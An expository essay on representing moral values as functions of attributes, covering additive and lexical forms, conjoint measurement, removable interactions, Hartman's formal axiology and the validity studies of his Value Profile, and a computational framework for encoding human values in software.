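# Writing moral values as functions of attributes, and testing them against what a society values

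## What it means to write a value as a function of attributes

A value function is a rule for calculating how good something is. It takes a list of an option's attributes, meaning the describable aspects that may affect its value, and returns a number, with higher numbers for better options. Economists, psychologists and moral philosophers have proposed such rules. Public bodies have also used them, with health services ranking treatments and transplant services ranking patients.

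Suppose a rescuer can save one life or five, and in doing so either keeps or breaks a promise to somebody else. The four possible rescues differ in two attributes: the number of lives saved and whether the promise is kept. Anyone who ranks or rates these rescues as better or worse makes a value judgement. The questions are whether a formula with only those two attributes can reproduce people's judgements, and how anybody could tell whether it is the right formula.

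### Why some function must exist

To write a value as a function of attributes is partly to claim that the value supervenes on other properties, which most moral philosophers accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) sums up the relation between two sets of properties, A and B, in a slogan: "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". In ethics, A is value and B is everything else about the case. The encyclopedia's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongly embezzles a client's money. If a second act matched his in the amount taken, the method, his customers' trust in him, how he used the money and all the consequences, it seems impossible that the second act could be right.

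A function, in the mathematical sense, is an assignment that never gives two outputs for one input. Write B(a) for the full list of an option's other properties. Supervenience then means that whenever B(a) = B(b), the value of a equals the value of b, and this is exactly the condition under which some function f exists with

value of a = f(B(a)).

So anyone who accepts supervenience already accepts that value is a function of other properties, but this commits them to very little. The function might be an endless table with a separate entry for every possible situation and no pattern. If the list B(a) includes every property, the claim is trivial, because value itself is then on the list. Supervenience also doesn't explain why value varies as it does, or settle whether anyone can define "good" in terms of the properties on the list.

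A stronger and more debatable claim is that a few attributes are enough. Two rescues might save the same number of lives and both keep the promise, but differ in whether the rescuer caused the accident. If that difference affects their value, a function of only the first two attributes will wrongly give them the same number. Another strong claim is that the function is simple enough to write down and estimate from a manageable number of judgements.

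Another claim is that the function is stable, so that a formula estimated from one group this year holds for other groups and later years. The evidence for this is discouraging. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) argue in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that people and cultures rank values differently and that the rankings shift over time, as when growing awareness of environmental damage makes sustainability more important to people. They add that people temporarily compromise on values they still hold. For example, an employee who prizes honesty may keep something from a client during a negotiation because her manager asks her to. A record of her choices that week would understate the weight she gives to honesty.

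The discussion so far blurs the distinction between the value a thing has and the value people attribute to it, which matters for every attempt at measurement. In 1988 the philosopher James Klagge distinguished ontological supervenience, which concerns value itself, from ascriptive supervenience, which concerns judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the ascriptive kind as a rule that anyone who treats two circumstances as ethically different while believing them identical in every other respect makes a mistake. People do make such mistakes, and if a respondent gives the same rescue seven points out of ten on Monday and five on Friday, no function of the rescue's attributes can reproduce both scores. Surveys and experiments collect only attributed values, so inferring the value that options really have requires a further argument that these people judge well.

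### The additive form and its rivals

The most common proposal for a simple form is additive. With n attributes, and x = (x₁, ..., xₙ) for an option's levels on them,

v(x) = w₁·v₁(x₁) + ... + wₙ·vₙ(xₙ).

Each vᵢ converts the level of one attribute into a score, say from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best. The weight wᵢ is how much total value rises when that attribute alone goes from worst to best, so it can only be interpreted alongside that range. Lives saved will get a much larger weight if the options run from one life to five hundred than if they run from one to five. The question "how much do lives matter compared with promises?" therefore has no numerical answer unless the ranges are specified.

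An additive value function doesn't have to be proportional to the amount of each attribute. *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* (multiple criteria decision making), by Bouyssou and Pirlot, describes a shopper who prefers three pairs of trousers and no jacket to three jackets and no trousers, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. No formula with a fixed value per garment can produce both preferences. An additive formula can if extra pairs of trousers add less to the score. Suppose three pairs score 3, six pairs score 4, and three jackets score 2. Then three pairs score higher than three jackets (3 against 2), and three of each score higher than six pairs (5 against 4). In an additive formula, however, the score for trousers cannot depend on how many jackets the shopper has.

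Several other forms compete with it. In a multiplicative function the scores multiply, so that an attribute matters more when the others stand high, and a zero on one of them wipes out the rest. A function with interactions keeps the sum and adds a term for a combination of attributes. With two attributes this gives

v(x) = w₁·v₁(x₁) + w₂·v₂(x₂) + w₁₂·v₁(x₁)·v₂(x₂),

where a negative w₁₂ would mean, for instance, that the promise counts for less when more lives are at stake. A lexical rule works as a dictionary does: compare the options on the most important attribute, and look at the next only to break a tie. Under such a rule with lives first, no promise, however solemn, ever makes up for a single life.

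Some moral philosophers defend something close to the lexical form, and some deny that moral considerations add up at all. Held (1983), in *The Validity of Moral Theories*, holds that duty should sometimes take priority over a calculation of benefits and harms, and that a strong enough concern for consequences should sometimes override a duty. Her view is neither additive nor strictly lexical, since a lexical priority can never be overridden.

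### Ordinal and interval scales

Which of these forms is correct depends partly on what the numbers mean. Suppose that a person can only say, of any two options, which is at least as good as the other, and write a ≽ b for "a is at least as good as b". A value function V represents her judgements if

a ≽ b exactly when V(a) ≥ V(b).

For such a V to exist, her judgements must be complete (she can compare any two options) and transitive (if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c). Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that for a finite set of options these two conditions are also enough. V is not unique, because squaring it when all its values are positive, or applying any other transformation that preserves order, gives new numbers that represent the same judgements. Since only the order of the numbers has meaning, they form an ordinal scale.

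On an ordinal scale, a sum can often be rewritten as a product, or a product as a sum, without changing how the options rank. If V is a sum, its exponential is a product with the same ranking. The logarithm likewise turns a product of positive scores into a sum. Luce and Narens (1983) observe that classical physics conventionally represents combinations of quantities by products, and that logarithms would give an equally satisfactory additive version. This conversion fails when a score can be zero or negative, because such scores have no logarithm.

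An interval scale carries more information than an ordinal scale because differences on it are also meaningful. For example, we can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, but we can't square the readings, because that could change which of two temperature differences is larger. The claim "keeping the promise matters three times as much here as there" would describe the judge's values if value judgements were on an interval scale, but only the numbers on the questionnaire if they were on an ordinal scale. Decision theorists have several ways to learn more than the order, such as asking people to compare gambles or differences ("is the step from a to b bigger than the step from c to d?"). When options have several attributes, another method needs only the ranking.

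### When a ranking reveals an additive function

Nobody can lay the value of a promise end to end with the value of a life, the way physicists can lay rods to build a scale of length. The theory of additive conjoint measurement instead uses changes in one attribute to measure changes in another. The economist Gérard Debreu published one version in 1960, in a paper reprinted in his collected works as Debreu (1983), *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey developed the theory independently and published their version in 1964.

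Debreu plots one attribute along each axis of a plane and draws curves through options of equal value. If the two axes can be stretched so that these curves become parallel straight lines, then value is a sum of the stretched attributes. He uses an older theorem that characterises which families of curves can be straightened in this way.

Luce and Tukey worked with algebraic conditions on the ranking. Let a, b, c be levels of one attribute and x, y, z levels of the other, and assume that the ranking is complete and transitive and that both attributes affect it.

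The simplest condition is independence, also called single cancellation. It requires that if (a, x) ≽ (b, x) for one level x, then (a, y) ≽ (b, y) for every level y, and likewise with the two attributes swapped. For example, if keeping the promise is better when one life is at stake, it must also be better when five are.

Double cancellation concerns trade-offs:

if (a, y) ≽ (b, x) and (b, z) ≽ (c, y), then (a, z) ≽ (c, x).

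For example, the promise might be broken, half kept or fully kept. Suppose someone thinks that saving one life with the promise half kept is at least as good as saving three with it broken, and that saving three with it fully kept is at least as good as saving five with it half kept. Keeping each half of the promise then makes up for at least two lives, so keeping all of it should make up for at least four. She should therefore rank saving one life with the promise fully kept at least as high as saving five with it broken. If she doesn't, no additive function can represent her judgements, however we rescale lives and promise-keeping.

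Two further conditions make the measuring rod usable. Solvability requires that a change in one attribute can always be offset by a change in the other, so for any a, b and x there is some y that makes (b, y) exactly as good as (a, x). The Archimedean condition rules out infinitely large differences, so enough equal steps on an attribute will exceed any given difference. A lexical rule violates the Archimedean condition when the attributes have enough levels.

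When all these conditions hold, functions v₁ and v₂ exist such that

(a, x) ≽ (b, y) exactly when v₁(a) + v₂(x) ≥ v₁(b) + v₂(y),

and any other pair that does the job has the form αv₁ + β₁ and αv₂ + β₂, with the same positive α in both. The scores therefore lie on interval scales, although the person did no more than rank. With three or more attributes that matter, independence for every subset of them does the work of double cancellation.

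Independence and double cancellation follow from additivity, so a single clear violation of either refutes it. Solvability does not follow from additivity, and it fails in many moral cases because some attributes are discrete, such as whether a promise is kept or broken. Gonzales notes that the standard theorems require solvability of every attribute, which rules out applications with discrete attributes. An additive function may still exist in such cases, but its scores may no longer be unique. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* examines when they are unique for sets with finitely many levels.

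### Four rescues and three respondents

Double cancellation can't be tested with only two levels of each attribute, so independence is the only substantive condition left to test. Suppose three respondents rate the four rescues from 0 to 10.

| Rescue | Anna | Ben | Ben, squared | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One life, promise broken | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One life, promise kept | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
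| Five lives, promise broken | 7 | 7 | 49 | 8 |
| Five lives, promise kept | 9 | 8 | 64 | 7 |

For Anna, keeping the promise adds two points whether one life is at stake or five, so her ratings are additive as they stand. Each rating starts at 2, goes up by 5 if five lives are at stake rather than one, and goes up by 2 if the promise is kept.

For Ben, the promise adds three points when one life is at stake and only one point when five are, so the two attributes seem to interact, with the promise mattering less beside a larger rescue. This interaction disappears if his ratings are squared, because the promise then adds 15 points in both cases. Squaring does not change his ranking, so if his ratings are only ordinal, the squared numbers express his values as well as the originals do. Squaring can also create an interaction. Anna's original ratings have none, but after squaring, the promise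 adds 12 points in one case and 32 in the other.

Clara thinks keeping the promise makes the small rescue better and the large one worse, perhaps because she finds it frivolous to mind an appointment while five people are in danger. No order-preserving transformation can make her ratings additive, because an additive function would have to score the kept promise higher than the broken one to match her first two ratings, and lower to match her last two.

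The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus drew this distinction for experimental data in 1978. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues restate it in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (2011) for two-by-two tables, where interactions that cross are non-removable and those that do not cross can vanish under rescaling. The crossing may show on only one of the two possible graphs of the data. Clara's lines cross when lives are on the horizontal axis, but not when the promise is. To show that rescaling can be more than a trick, they borrow Loftus's example of a 100-kilometre drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h and going from 60 to 70 are equal gains in speed, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second about 14. Whether the starting speed "interacts" with the increase therefore depends on whether one cares about speed or time.

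Garcia Marques et al. (2014) point out that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two table (one for each attribute and one for the interaction) is always uninterpretable. In Ben's ratings, the lives are worth 5 points on average and the promise 2, while the interaction, half the gap between 3 and 1, is worth 1. The interaction is the smallest effect, so it is uninterpretable. In Clara's ratings, the lives are again worth 5, the promise 1 and the interaction 2, so the average benefit of keeping the promise is uninterpretable.

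A respondent who gives both five-life rescues the same rating is an intermediate case. Strictly, her ratings also refute additivity if she cares about the promise when one life is at stake. But she may have had a small preference that the scale gave her no room to express, especially if she rated both rescues 10. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such patterns borderline, because failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that there is none.

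Experienced researchers make these errors too. A review of the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging* found 66 statistically significant two-by-two interactions, of which only four could be classified as non-removable. In the same study, only four of the 100 psychology students and faculty members who answered a questionnaire recognised a removable interaction. Someone who wants to treat Ben's shrinking difference as a fact about his values therefore needs a reason to think that his ratings form an interval scale. The psychologist Norman Anderson's parallelism test is meant to provide one.

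Anna and Ben also rank the four rescues identically, with lives first and the promise second. A lexical rule gives the same ranking. To distinguish it from an additive rule, an investigator has to offer smaller steps, such as a slightly better chance of saving one life. If value is additive and the promise counts for anything, the promise will outweigh a small enough improvement in that chance, whereas under the lexical rule it can't outweigh any improvement, however small.

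### Ways of testing a value function

An investigator who has estimated a value function from people's judgements can test it in several ways, which answer different questions.

Fit is how closely the function reproduces the judgements it came from. Bad fit is a warning that the function may be wrong, though the fault may lie in the response scale. Domingue et al. (2022) show that common statistical models tend to report spurious interactions when their assumptions do not match the way the outcome was measured. Good fit is weak evidence for a function that has nearly as many adjustable numbers as there are ratings. An additive function for the four rescues has three adjustable numbers, a starting point and two weights. Adding a weight for the interaction makes four, which is enough to fit any four ratings, even random ones.

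Averaging can also produce a misleadingly good fit. Suppose that half a population judges as Clara does, so that the kept promise adds three points with one life at stake and subtracts one with five. For the other half, it subtracts one point with one life at stake and adds three with five. On average the promise adds exactly one point in both cases, so the averages are additive even though no individual's judgements are. Anyone who states what a society values therefore has to specify whose judgements they used and how they combined them.

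Predicting new judgements is a harder test. Bouyssou and Pirlot imagine an islander who compares five rods, singly and in a few end-to-end pairs, and then looks for numbers to express their lengths. The lengths 14, 15, 20, 21 and 28 agree with every comparison he made, and so do 14, 16, 17, 18 and 29. The two lists differ on a comparison he did not make. Rods two and three together equal rods one and four in the first list (35 against 35) but are longer in the second (33 against 32). Making that comparison would eliminate at least one list. New value judgements eliminate rival weights in the same way. But successful prediction shows only that the function matches what people will say, including any prejudice they share.

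Repeatability is how closely a person's answers agree when she faces the same options again. A value function gives each list of attributes a single number, so her inconsistency limits how well any such function can fit her answers. If her answers change within an hour, the likely cause is carelessness or indecision. If they change after a year, she may have changed her mind, in which case the old function was right about her old values. Repeatable answers can still be wrong, since a person can make the same mistake for decades.

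Weights can also reflect how the questions were asked rather than what the respondent values, so it helps to compare elicitation methods. If Ben gives the promise a large weight when he rates rescues one at a time but almost none when he chooses between pairs, the weight depends partly on the method. If the methods agree, the result is less likely to be an artefact of one of them, although they can still share a defect, such as a description that leaves out something respondents would have cared about.

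The remaining test is whether the people the function is meant to represent, or those who have to live under it, endorse its ranking when they see it. This test can expose problems the others miss, especially an attribute that nobody thought to include. It also raises the question of what it could mean for a claim about value to pass a test at all.

Held answers by analogy with science. Just as a physicist derives a prediction from a theory, one can derive a particular instruction from a general principle and a description of the circumstances. For example, "do not torture human beings" implies "do not torture this person in this prison". One must then act, or approve or disapprove of what somebody else does, and judge whether that was right. A person who does what the theory forbade and judges that she acted rightly has evidence against the theory. Held wants theories tested against moral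 experience, by which she means choosing, approving and living with the outcome in actual situations. Someone who believes in deserved punishment, for instance, may watch a wrongdoer receive it and find that he disapproves. Held insists that this is more than a check for coherence, whereas running a thought experiment, or asking whether one could will a maxim as a universal law, as Kant recommended, only compares one part of a theory with another.

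An obvious objection is that the judgement "I acted rightly" already depends on some moral theory, which makes the test circular. Held replies that scientific observations also depend on theory to some extent, and that a test needs only some independence. This is fair, but it leaves open how much independence moral judgements have. Critics also object that people disagree too much about ethics. Held answers that they are comparing easy observations ("the litmus paper has turned blue") with hard moral cases, such as a particular abortion. She expects people to agree on simple moral questions, such as whether it is better to be free of severe pain when all else is equal, about as widely as they agree on what they perceive.

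By this standard, rating an imagined rescue does not yet test anything moral, even if the ratings are repeatable and a formula fits and predicts them well. Acceptance by people who live under the formula comes closer. But Held denies that acceptance makes a moral theory valid. Anyone may dispute a prevailing theory on the basis of her own tests, and Held points out that theories first held by a few isolated rebels have later prevailed. Patients may accept a ranking because they trust the hospital, or reject it because it puts them last. Held would let people discount a reaction that they trace to nausea, habit or popular opinion, which is sensible, but it also lets defenders of a formula explain away inconvenient protests. Doctors' refusal to follow a ranking is therefore evidence against the formula, and its strength depends on the reasons they can give.

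## Defining value by properties: Hartman's axiology and a computational successor

Robert S. Hartman (1910–1973), a philosopher who taught in Mexico and the United States, proposed a value function that does not require surveying people's judgements. He defined a thing as good to the degree that it has the properties contained in its concept. Anyone who knows what a chair is supposed to be can then work out how good a particular chair is by inspecting it. Hartman based a science of value on this idea in *The Knowledge of Good* (2002), the posthumous English version of a book first published in Spanish in 1965. He called the science formal axiology and compared its arrival with Galileo's revolution in physics.

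### Counting the properties of a chair

Suppose the concept of a chair contains four properties: a chair has a seat, it has a back, it stands at about knee height, and it bears a person's weight. Let xᵢ be 1 if a given chair has property i and 0 if it doesn't. Its value is then

v = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄,

which is an additive value function with equal weights. Hartman translates the count into ordinary value words. A chair with all four properties is good, one with more than half of them is fair, one with exactly half is average, and one with fewer than half is bad. So a chair without a back is fair, and if it also collapses when someone sits on it, it is average. Sixteen combinations of the four properties are possible, and six of them contain exactly two, so six quite different pieces of furniture all count as average chairs.

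### Three kinds of value

Hartman ranks kinds of value by how many properties a thing's concept contains. Rivera Jiménez (1971) describes the scheme in *Estudio de la correlación entre el Inventario Multifásico de la Personalidad*, a psychology thesis at the National Autonomous University of Mexico. Systemic value belongs to things whose concept has finitely many properties, such as a geometrical circle, since a figure either meets the definition or isn't a circle. Extrinsic value goes with a countably infinite set of properties, which one could list forever without finishing, like the whole numbers. Useful everyday things belong here, so the four properties of the chair were a simplification. Intrinsic value goes with an uncountably infinite set, which no list could exhaust, like the points on a line. Hartman's main example is a person regarded as a unique whole.

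A set's cardinal number is its size. Hartman gives systemic value a finite number n, extrinsic value the smallest infinite cardinal, ℵ₀ (aleph-null), and intrinsic value the next one, ℵ₁. Since n < ℵ₀ < ℵ₁, people rank above useful things, and useful things above constructions of the mind. But the three kinds of value are also ways of looking at the same object. An employer can treat a nurse as a number on the payroll (systemic), as a skilled worker (extrinsic) or as the particular person she is (intrinsic).

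Each kind of value can be valued or devalued in each of the three ways, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. For example, someone who treasures a useful object as irreplaceable values an extrinsic value intrinsically, and someone who uses a person as a spare part devalues an intrinsic value extrinsically. Hartman ranked the combinations from best to worst on theoretical grounds and built a psychological test on the ranking.

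### The Hartman Value Profile

Hartman produced the first version of the test in Spanish in the 1960s with the help of Mario Cárdenas Trigos. According to the Hartman Institute's *The Hartman Value Profile*, respondents rank 18 words or phrases from best to worst, then rank a second set of 18 that concerns themselves. Each item is meant to express one of the 18 combinations in everyday language; "A good meal", for instance, expresses one of the positive ones. The scorer compares each respondent's order with the theoretical order. If an item is sixth in the theoretical order and the respondent ranks it ninth, the deviation is three places. Larger deviations indicate a poorer capacity to judge value. Hartman's original method of interpretation involved over 100 such calculations.

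The usual test of fit counts a mismatch with people's judgements against the value function. Hartman's scoring instead treats a mismatch as the respondent's error, so nobody's ranking can be evidence against the theory.

Rivera Jiménez defends this, arguing that the test must measure what it claims to measure because it rests on the logic of value, much as natural science rests on mathematics. But whether readers take a particular phrase to express a particular formula, and whether misranking the phrases reveals anything about those readers, are empirical questions that a correct theory of value wouldn't settle. She also concedes that nobody had yet validated the test by psychology's usual standards, and her thesis was an attempt to start.

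### What the validity studies found

Rivera Jiménez gave the test to first-year medical students, all men, and 60 completed it. They also took the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire for detecting psychological problems. On the first list, the students' rankings differed from Hartman's by a total of 41.8 places on average, or a little over two places per item. Random rankings would average about 108. On the second list, the average was 48.5. The students largely shared Hartman's order, though rough agreement about which things are good and which are bad would be enough to produce much of this match.

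She then correlated 36 scales from Hartman's test with ten clinical scales from the inventory. About 18 of the 360 correlations should pass the conventional 5% threshold by chance. Considerably more did, which impressed her. But many of the 36 scales are recombinations of the same rankings, so one chance association can show up several times. Her specific predictions are a better test. She expected, for example, that the scales for intrinsic value in the self-ranking would rise with depression, and that the scales for systemic value would rise with psychasthenia (roughly, obsessive anxiety). Her four hypotheses cover 14 correlations, the largest of which was 0.24, so none reached the 0.25 needed to pass the 5% threshold.

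In a larger Mexican thesis, *Validación del Perfil de Valores de Hartman (PVH)*, Stolar Mendelsberg judges the test suitable for psychological research in Mexico. The sample was 329 undergraduates from three schools in Mexico City, 72% of them women. For each of the 36 items, significantly more students placed the item on the side the theory predicts, good or bad, than on the other. For "a good meal", 97.6% chose the predicted side. Most of the test's scores also correlated significantly with questionnaires on self-esteem and self-concept, especially the scores from the self-ranking. Stolar Mendelsberg also reports high reliability.

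Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Five experts all agreed that the items follow Hartman's theory, but they had all studied the theory and used the test professionally, and they were judging whether the items match the theory, not whether the theory is true. A statistical analysis reduced 49 scores to four factors that accounted for 74.87% of the variation, which is unsurprising because all 49 scores come from two rankings. The good-or-bad comparison doesn't test the order within each half. People with low self-esteem could well rank statements about themselves unusually even if value has nothing to do with infinite sets.

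Both theses come from a university rather than a company that sells the test, but neither author was a complete outsider. Hartman and Cárdenas supplied Rivera Jiménez with data and materials, and Stolar Mendelsberg says he wanted his work to pay tribute to Hartman.

Promoters and sellers make stronger claims. The Hartman Institute, a non-profit that promotes his work, says decades of academic and commercial studies show strong reliability and validity and no systematic bias by age, sex or race, but its description of the test gives no sample sizes or coefficients. Under its *Policy Statement on the Application of the Hartman Value Profile*, the institute does not certify particular applications, so a company's use of the test does not imply the institute's approval. One such company, ZERORISK HR, sells a hiring system based on the test. According to its *How is the reliability and validity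 of the ZERORISK assessment determined?*, candidates also rank two additional lists, and software compares these rankings with the first two. The comparison can reveal careless or inconsistent answers, but it does not show whether high scorers do the job better, which employers need to know.

### Objections to the axiom

The most familiar objection concerns good specimens of bad kinds. A thumbscrew that has every property of its concept is a good thumbscrew, but its existence does not make the world better. Hartman's defenders can reply that "good thumbscrew" means only good as a thumbscrew. They can add that the theory still condemns torture, because using a thumbscrew devalues a person, whose intrinsic value ranks above the value of any tool. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on ranking people above tools, and the axiom about fulfilling concepts does not supply that ranking without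 the claims about infinity.

A second difficulty is that some properties matter more than others. The chair without a back and the chair that cannot bear anyone's weight each have three of the four properties, so both are rated fair. A defender can say that the concept was too crude, and that bearing weight comprises several properties, such as strong legs, firm joints and a solid seat. A chair that collapses would then lose three points instead of one. But splitting a property in this way is equivalent to giving it more weight. Someone who thinks the back is more important can divide it into three properties too, and Hartman gives no rule for how finely to divide.

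The result also depends on which concept one applies. The chair without a back is a fair chair and a good stool. Hartman accepts this because he holds that things have value only under a concept. A shared language limits how far people can disagree about what a chair is, but it helps much less with "citizen" or "fair tax", because people dispute what those concepts contain.

The concept of a human being causes particular trouble. Stolar Mendelsberg explains that Hartman builds it from characteristics such as reason, consciousness and free will, and treats it as a norm for measuring any individual's value. A newborn baby or a patient with advanced dementia would meet the norm less fully than a healthy adult, and so would presumably be worth less. Hartman can answer that such people keep their full intrinsic value as unique individuals. But he then has two conflicting measures of the same person,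 and most people would want intrinsic value to govern how anybody treats her.

Infinite cardinals also create problems, because ℵ₁ + ℵ₁ = ℵ₁. If each person has value ℵ₁, five people have the same value as one, and a rescuer who can save either one life or five has no reason to choose the five. Removing a property from an infinite set also leaves its size unchanged. A kettle with ℵ₀ properties still has ℵ₀ when its handle breaks off, so the axiom no longer distinguishes a damaged kettle from a sound one. It is also unclear whether people have more properties than things do. A pebble lies at a definite distance from each of the uncountably many points in space, so it has at least as many properties as there are points on a line.

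A defender of Hartman may welcome some of this. Many people think it wrong to add lives up like quantities, and no number of kettles should be worth as much as a person. A defender can also read the infinities as a figure of speech, meaning that no description of a person is ever complete. But then the mathematics no longer supports ranking people above things. The ranking becomes a moral conviction, widely shared and perhaps correct, that Hartman has expressed in the notation of set theory.

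### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the British philosopher G. E. Moore argued against any definition of "good". If "good" meant "pleasant", for example, asking "this is pleasant, but is it good?" would be as pointless as asking "this is pleasant, but is it pleasant?". Yet people who understand both words can sensibly ask the first question. Moore concluded that being good is different from being pleasant, and that the same argument defeats any definition of "good" by natural properties, meaning roughly those that science could study.

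Hartman regarded Moore as a predecessor rather than an opponent. Moore had also held that a thing's goodness depends on its natural properties without being one of them, and Hartman thought he could explain how. Having a seat is one of a chair's properties, but a chair is good when it has all the properties that belong to the concept of a chair. A good horse matches the concept of a horse in the same way, although it has few other properties in common with a good chair. On this account "good" names a logical relation, so Moore's argument against identifying goodness with a natural property does not apply. This explains rather well how somebody can learn that a chair is good without learning its colour, height or material.

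Someone can understand that a thumbscrew completely fulfils its concept and still ask whether it is good, so Moore's question remains open. This doesn't quite refute Hartman, because an open question can have the answer "yes". As philosophers have long pointed out, people could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O before chemists settled the matter, even though water was H₂O all along. But the chemists had evidence that the two were the same substance, and Hartman has nothing comparable for goodness in general. He could treat his axiom as a stipulation, like the axioms of a geometry, and ask to be judged by its applications. However, stipulating what "good" means gives nobody a reason to pursue the things it picks out.

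In the eighteenth century, David Hume identified a related gap between statements about what is and statements about what ought to be. Hartman's answer is that a thing ought to have the properties its concept contains. A chair without a back "ought" to have one in the sense that it is incomplete as a chair. But whether its owner ought to repair it or burn it for warmth depends on what is worth doing, which the concept of a chair doesn't determine. Where a concept does seem to support moral conclusions, as Hartman's concept of a human being does, someone has already put an ideal into it.

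Data from the Value Profile can't close either gap. Even if everyone ranked the 18 items in Hartman's order, this would show only that people agree, not that they are right. The same limit applies to any formula that fits people's judgements.

### Brogan's statistical ethics

The philosopher Albert Brogan had kept the two questions apart in the 1920s, when he began measuring moral judgements with correlation statistics, which were then fairly new. In *Problems and Methods in Statistical Ethics*, a short account of the project, he describes asking hundreds of students to name the worst practices they knew of, which produced a list of 16. Murder is missing because the students didn't practise it, while dancing and smoking appear because a small minority objected to them. Groups at the University of Texas and elsewhere then ranked the practices from bad to worse, and separately by how often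 people engaged in them.

The most common correlation between the rankings of large student groups was 0.98, and men's and women's rankings of the practices in general also correlated at 0.98. When he asked about each sex separately, students applied a double standard, judging swearing, drinking and gambling worse in women and only idleness worse in men. Students also tended to think that the practices they ranked as worse were less common, with a correlation of about –0.57.

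These figures describe group averages, and Brogan noted that correlations between individuals would be lower. He also planned to test theories such as utilitarianism by checking how well their criteria matched the rankings, which is close to fitting a value function. But he denied that the average judgements were "normative in any sense". Some people's judgements might be more reasonable than the average and others less so.

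### Tying values to checkable properties

In *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2024), the computer scientists Osman and d'Inverno return to defining value by properties, but without Hartman's single meaning of "good". They want software to respect the values of the people it affects, and argue that this requires an exact representation of those values. Such representations are rare in their field. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), and found that most do not define values at all and rely heavily on people's preferences instead.

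Osman and d'Inverno represent a value as a branching diagram. An abstract value such as fairness is at the top, with more specific ideas of it below, and each branch can end in a property that a computer can check. Every item in the diagram can also have a number for its importance, from –1 (opposed) to 1 (most important). Their running example is uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. A group of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, so that nobody kept asking for help without offering any. Volunteers who support older people rejected this because the older people mostly ask for help rather than offer it. The volunteers understood fairness as sharing the work evenly among themselves.

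To measure how well some behaviour accords with a value, Osman and d'Inverno multiply each property's importance by the degree to which the behaviour satisfies it, add up the results, and divide by the number of properties. Suppose a community gives balanced requests an importance of 1 and evenly shared work an importance of 0.5. It satisfies the first to degree 0.5 and the second to degree 0.9. Its score for fairness is

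(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475.

This number is hard to interpret. Perfect satisfaction of both properties would give (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, so the community has achieved about 63% of the possible score, not 47.5%. The single mothers' diagram originally had a third property, which compared a member's requests with the number of times others had chosen her to help, but the mothers later gave it an importance of zero. If the programmer leaves it in the diagram instead of deleting it, the divisor rises from two to three and the score falls to about 0.32, although the community's behaviour and values haven't changed.

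A similar problem affects the importance of the abstract values, which Osman and d'Inverno compute by averaging the importance of the items directly below them. If fairness has two branches with importance 1 and 0.5, its importance is 0.75. If the members then notice a third aspect of fairness and give it an importance of 0.1, the importance of fairness drops to about 0.53. It is odd for a value to matter less because people have found one more minor thing to care about in it.

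Choosing the numbers is another difficulty. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) reports that three doctors in Barcelona agreed on an order for the values at their hospital: justice, then avoiding harm, then respect for patients' autonomy, then beneficence (doing good). Such an order is easy to turn into numbers, as Osman and d'Inverno note, but many sets of numbers fit it, and they can lead to different decisions. Suppose one policy fully achieves justice and nothing else, while a second fully achieves only the avoidance of harm and respect for autonomy. With importances of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the second policy wins by 1.7 to 1 before division. With 1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which fit the doctors' order equally well, the first wins by 1 to 0.5.

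Hartman leaves the modeller one very large decision, which is what the concept contains. Every property then counts equally, and the ranking of people, things and constructions holds for everyone. Osman and d'Inverno leave open which values to include, how important they are, how to combine them and whose opinions count (a company's, an elected board's or all the users', for example). Their model therefore avoids Hartman's implausible equal weights. It also makes few claims about what is really good, so a community of bigots could use it to measure accurately how far its members live up to bigoted values.

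They also expect the people concerned to agree on the abstract values and engineers to write the properties. Their own example shows how this division of labour can go wrong. Under their description of balanced give and take, members should not ask for more help than they offer, but the printed formula requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1 and gives higher satisfaction as the ratio rises. If the maximum ratio is 5, a member who makes eight requests and two offers scores 0.75, while one who makes two requests and eight offers scores –0.75. The error is easy to correct, but the single mothers could have approved the description and still received an app that gives the highest scores to members who ask for the most help relative to what they offer.

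## Arguments that moral considerations do not add up or share one scale

Hartman counted a thing's attributes, while Osman and d'Inverno weight the attributes and add them up. Both procedures assume that each attribute contributes to value independently of the others, and that all the contributions belong on one scale. Moral philosophers have argued against both assumptions. Some of their arguments, if they succeed, rule out only additive functions. Others would rule out every formula that anyone could write down, or every function whose outputs are numbers.

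### Moore's organic unities

In *Principia Ethica*, Moore warns against adding values as well as arguing against defining "good". He claims in the first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, that the value of what he calls an organic whole "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts".

Moore's example is the awareness of a beautiful object. A painting that nobody is aware of has little value, or none. Awareness is also part of every other experience, including ones worth hardly anything, such as staring at a blank wall. Suppose the unseen painting is worth 1 and seeing it is worth 50. If values added up, awareness would be worth 49, and staring at the wall would be worth about 49 too. Moore thinks it obviously isn't, so seeing the painting must be worth more than the sum of its parts.

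He insists that a part keeps exactly the same value inside the whole as outside it. To infer that the parts of a valuable whole must share its value would be like inferring that each of two stones is two because together they are two. On this view the extra value belongs to the combination:

value of the whole = v(a) + v(b) + c(a, b).

If awareness alone is worth 1, the painting example becomes 1 + 1 + 48. Other philosophers say instead that awareness itself is worth more in front of a painting, which gives 1 + 49. Both descriptions give 50, so we can't tell which is right from judgements about wholes. Either way, Moore's argument rules out an additive function of the parts but not functions with interactions.

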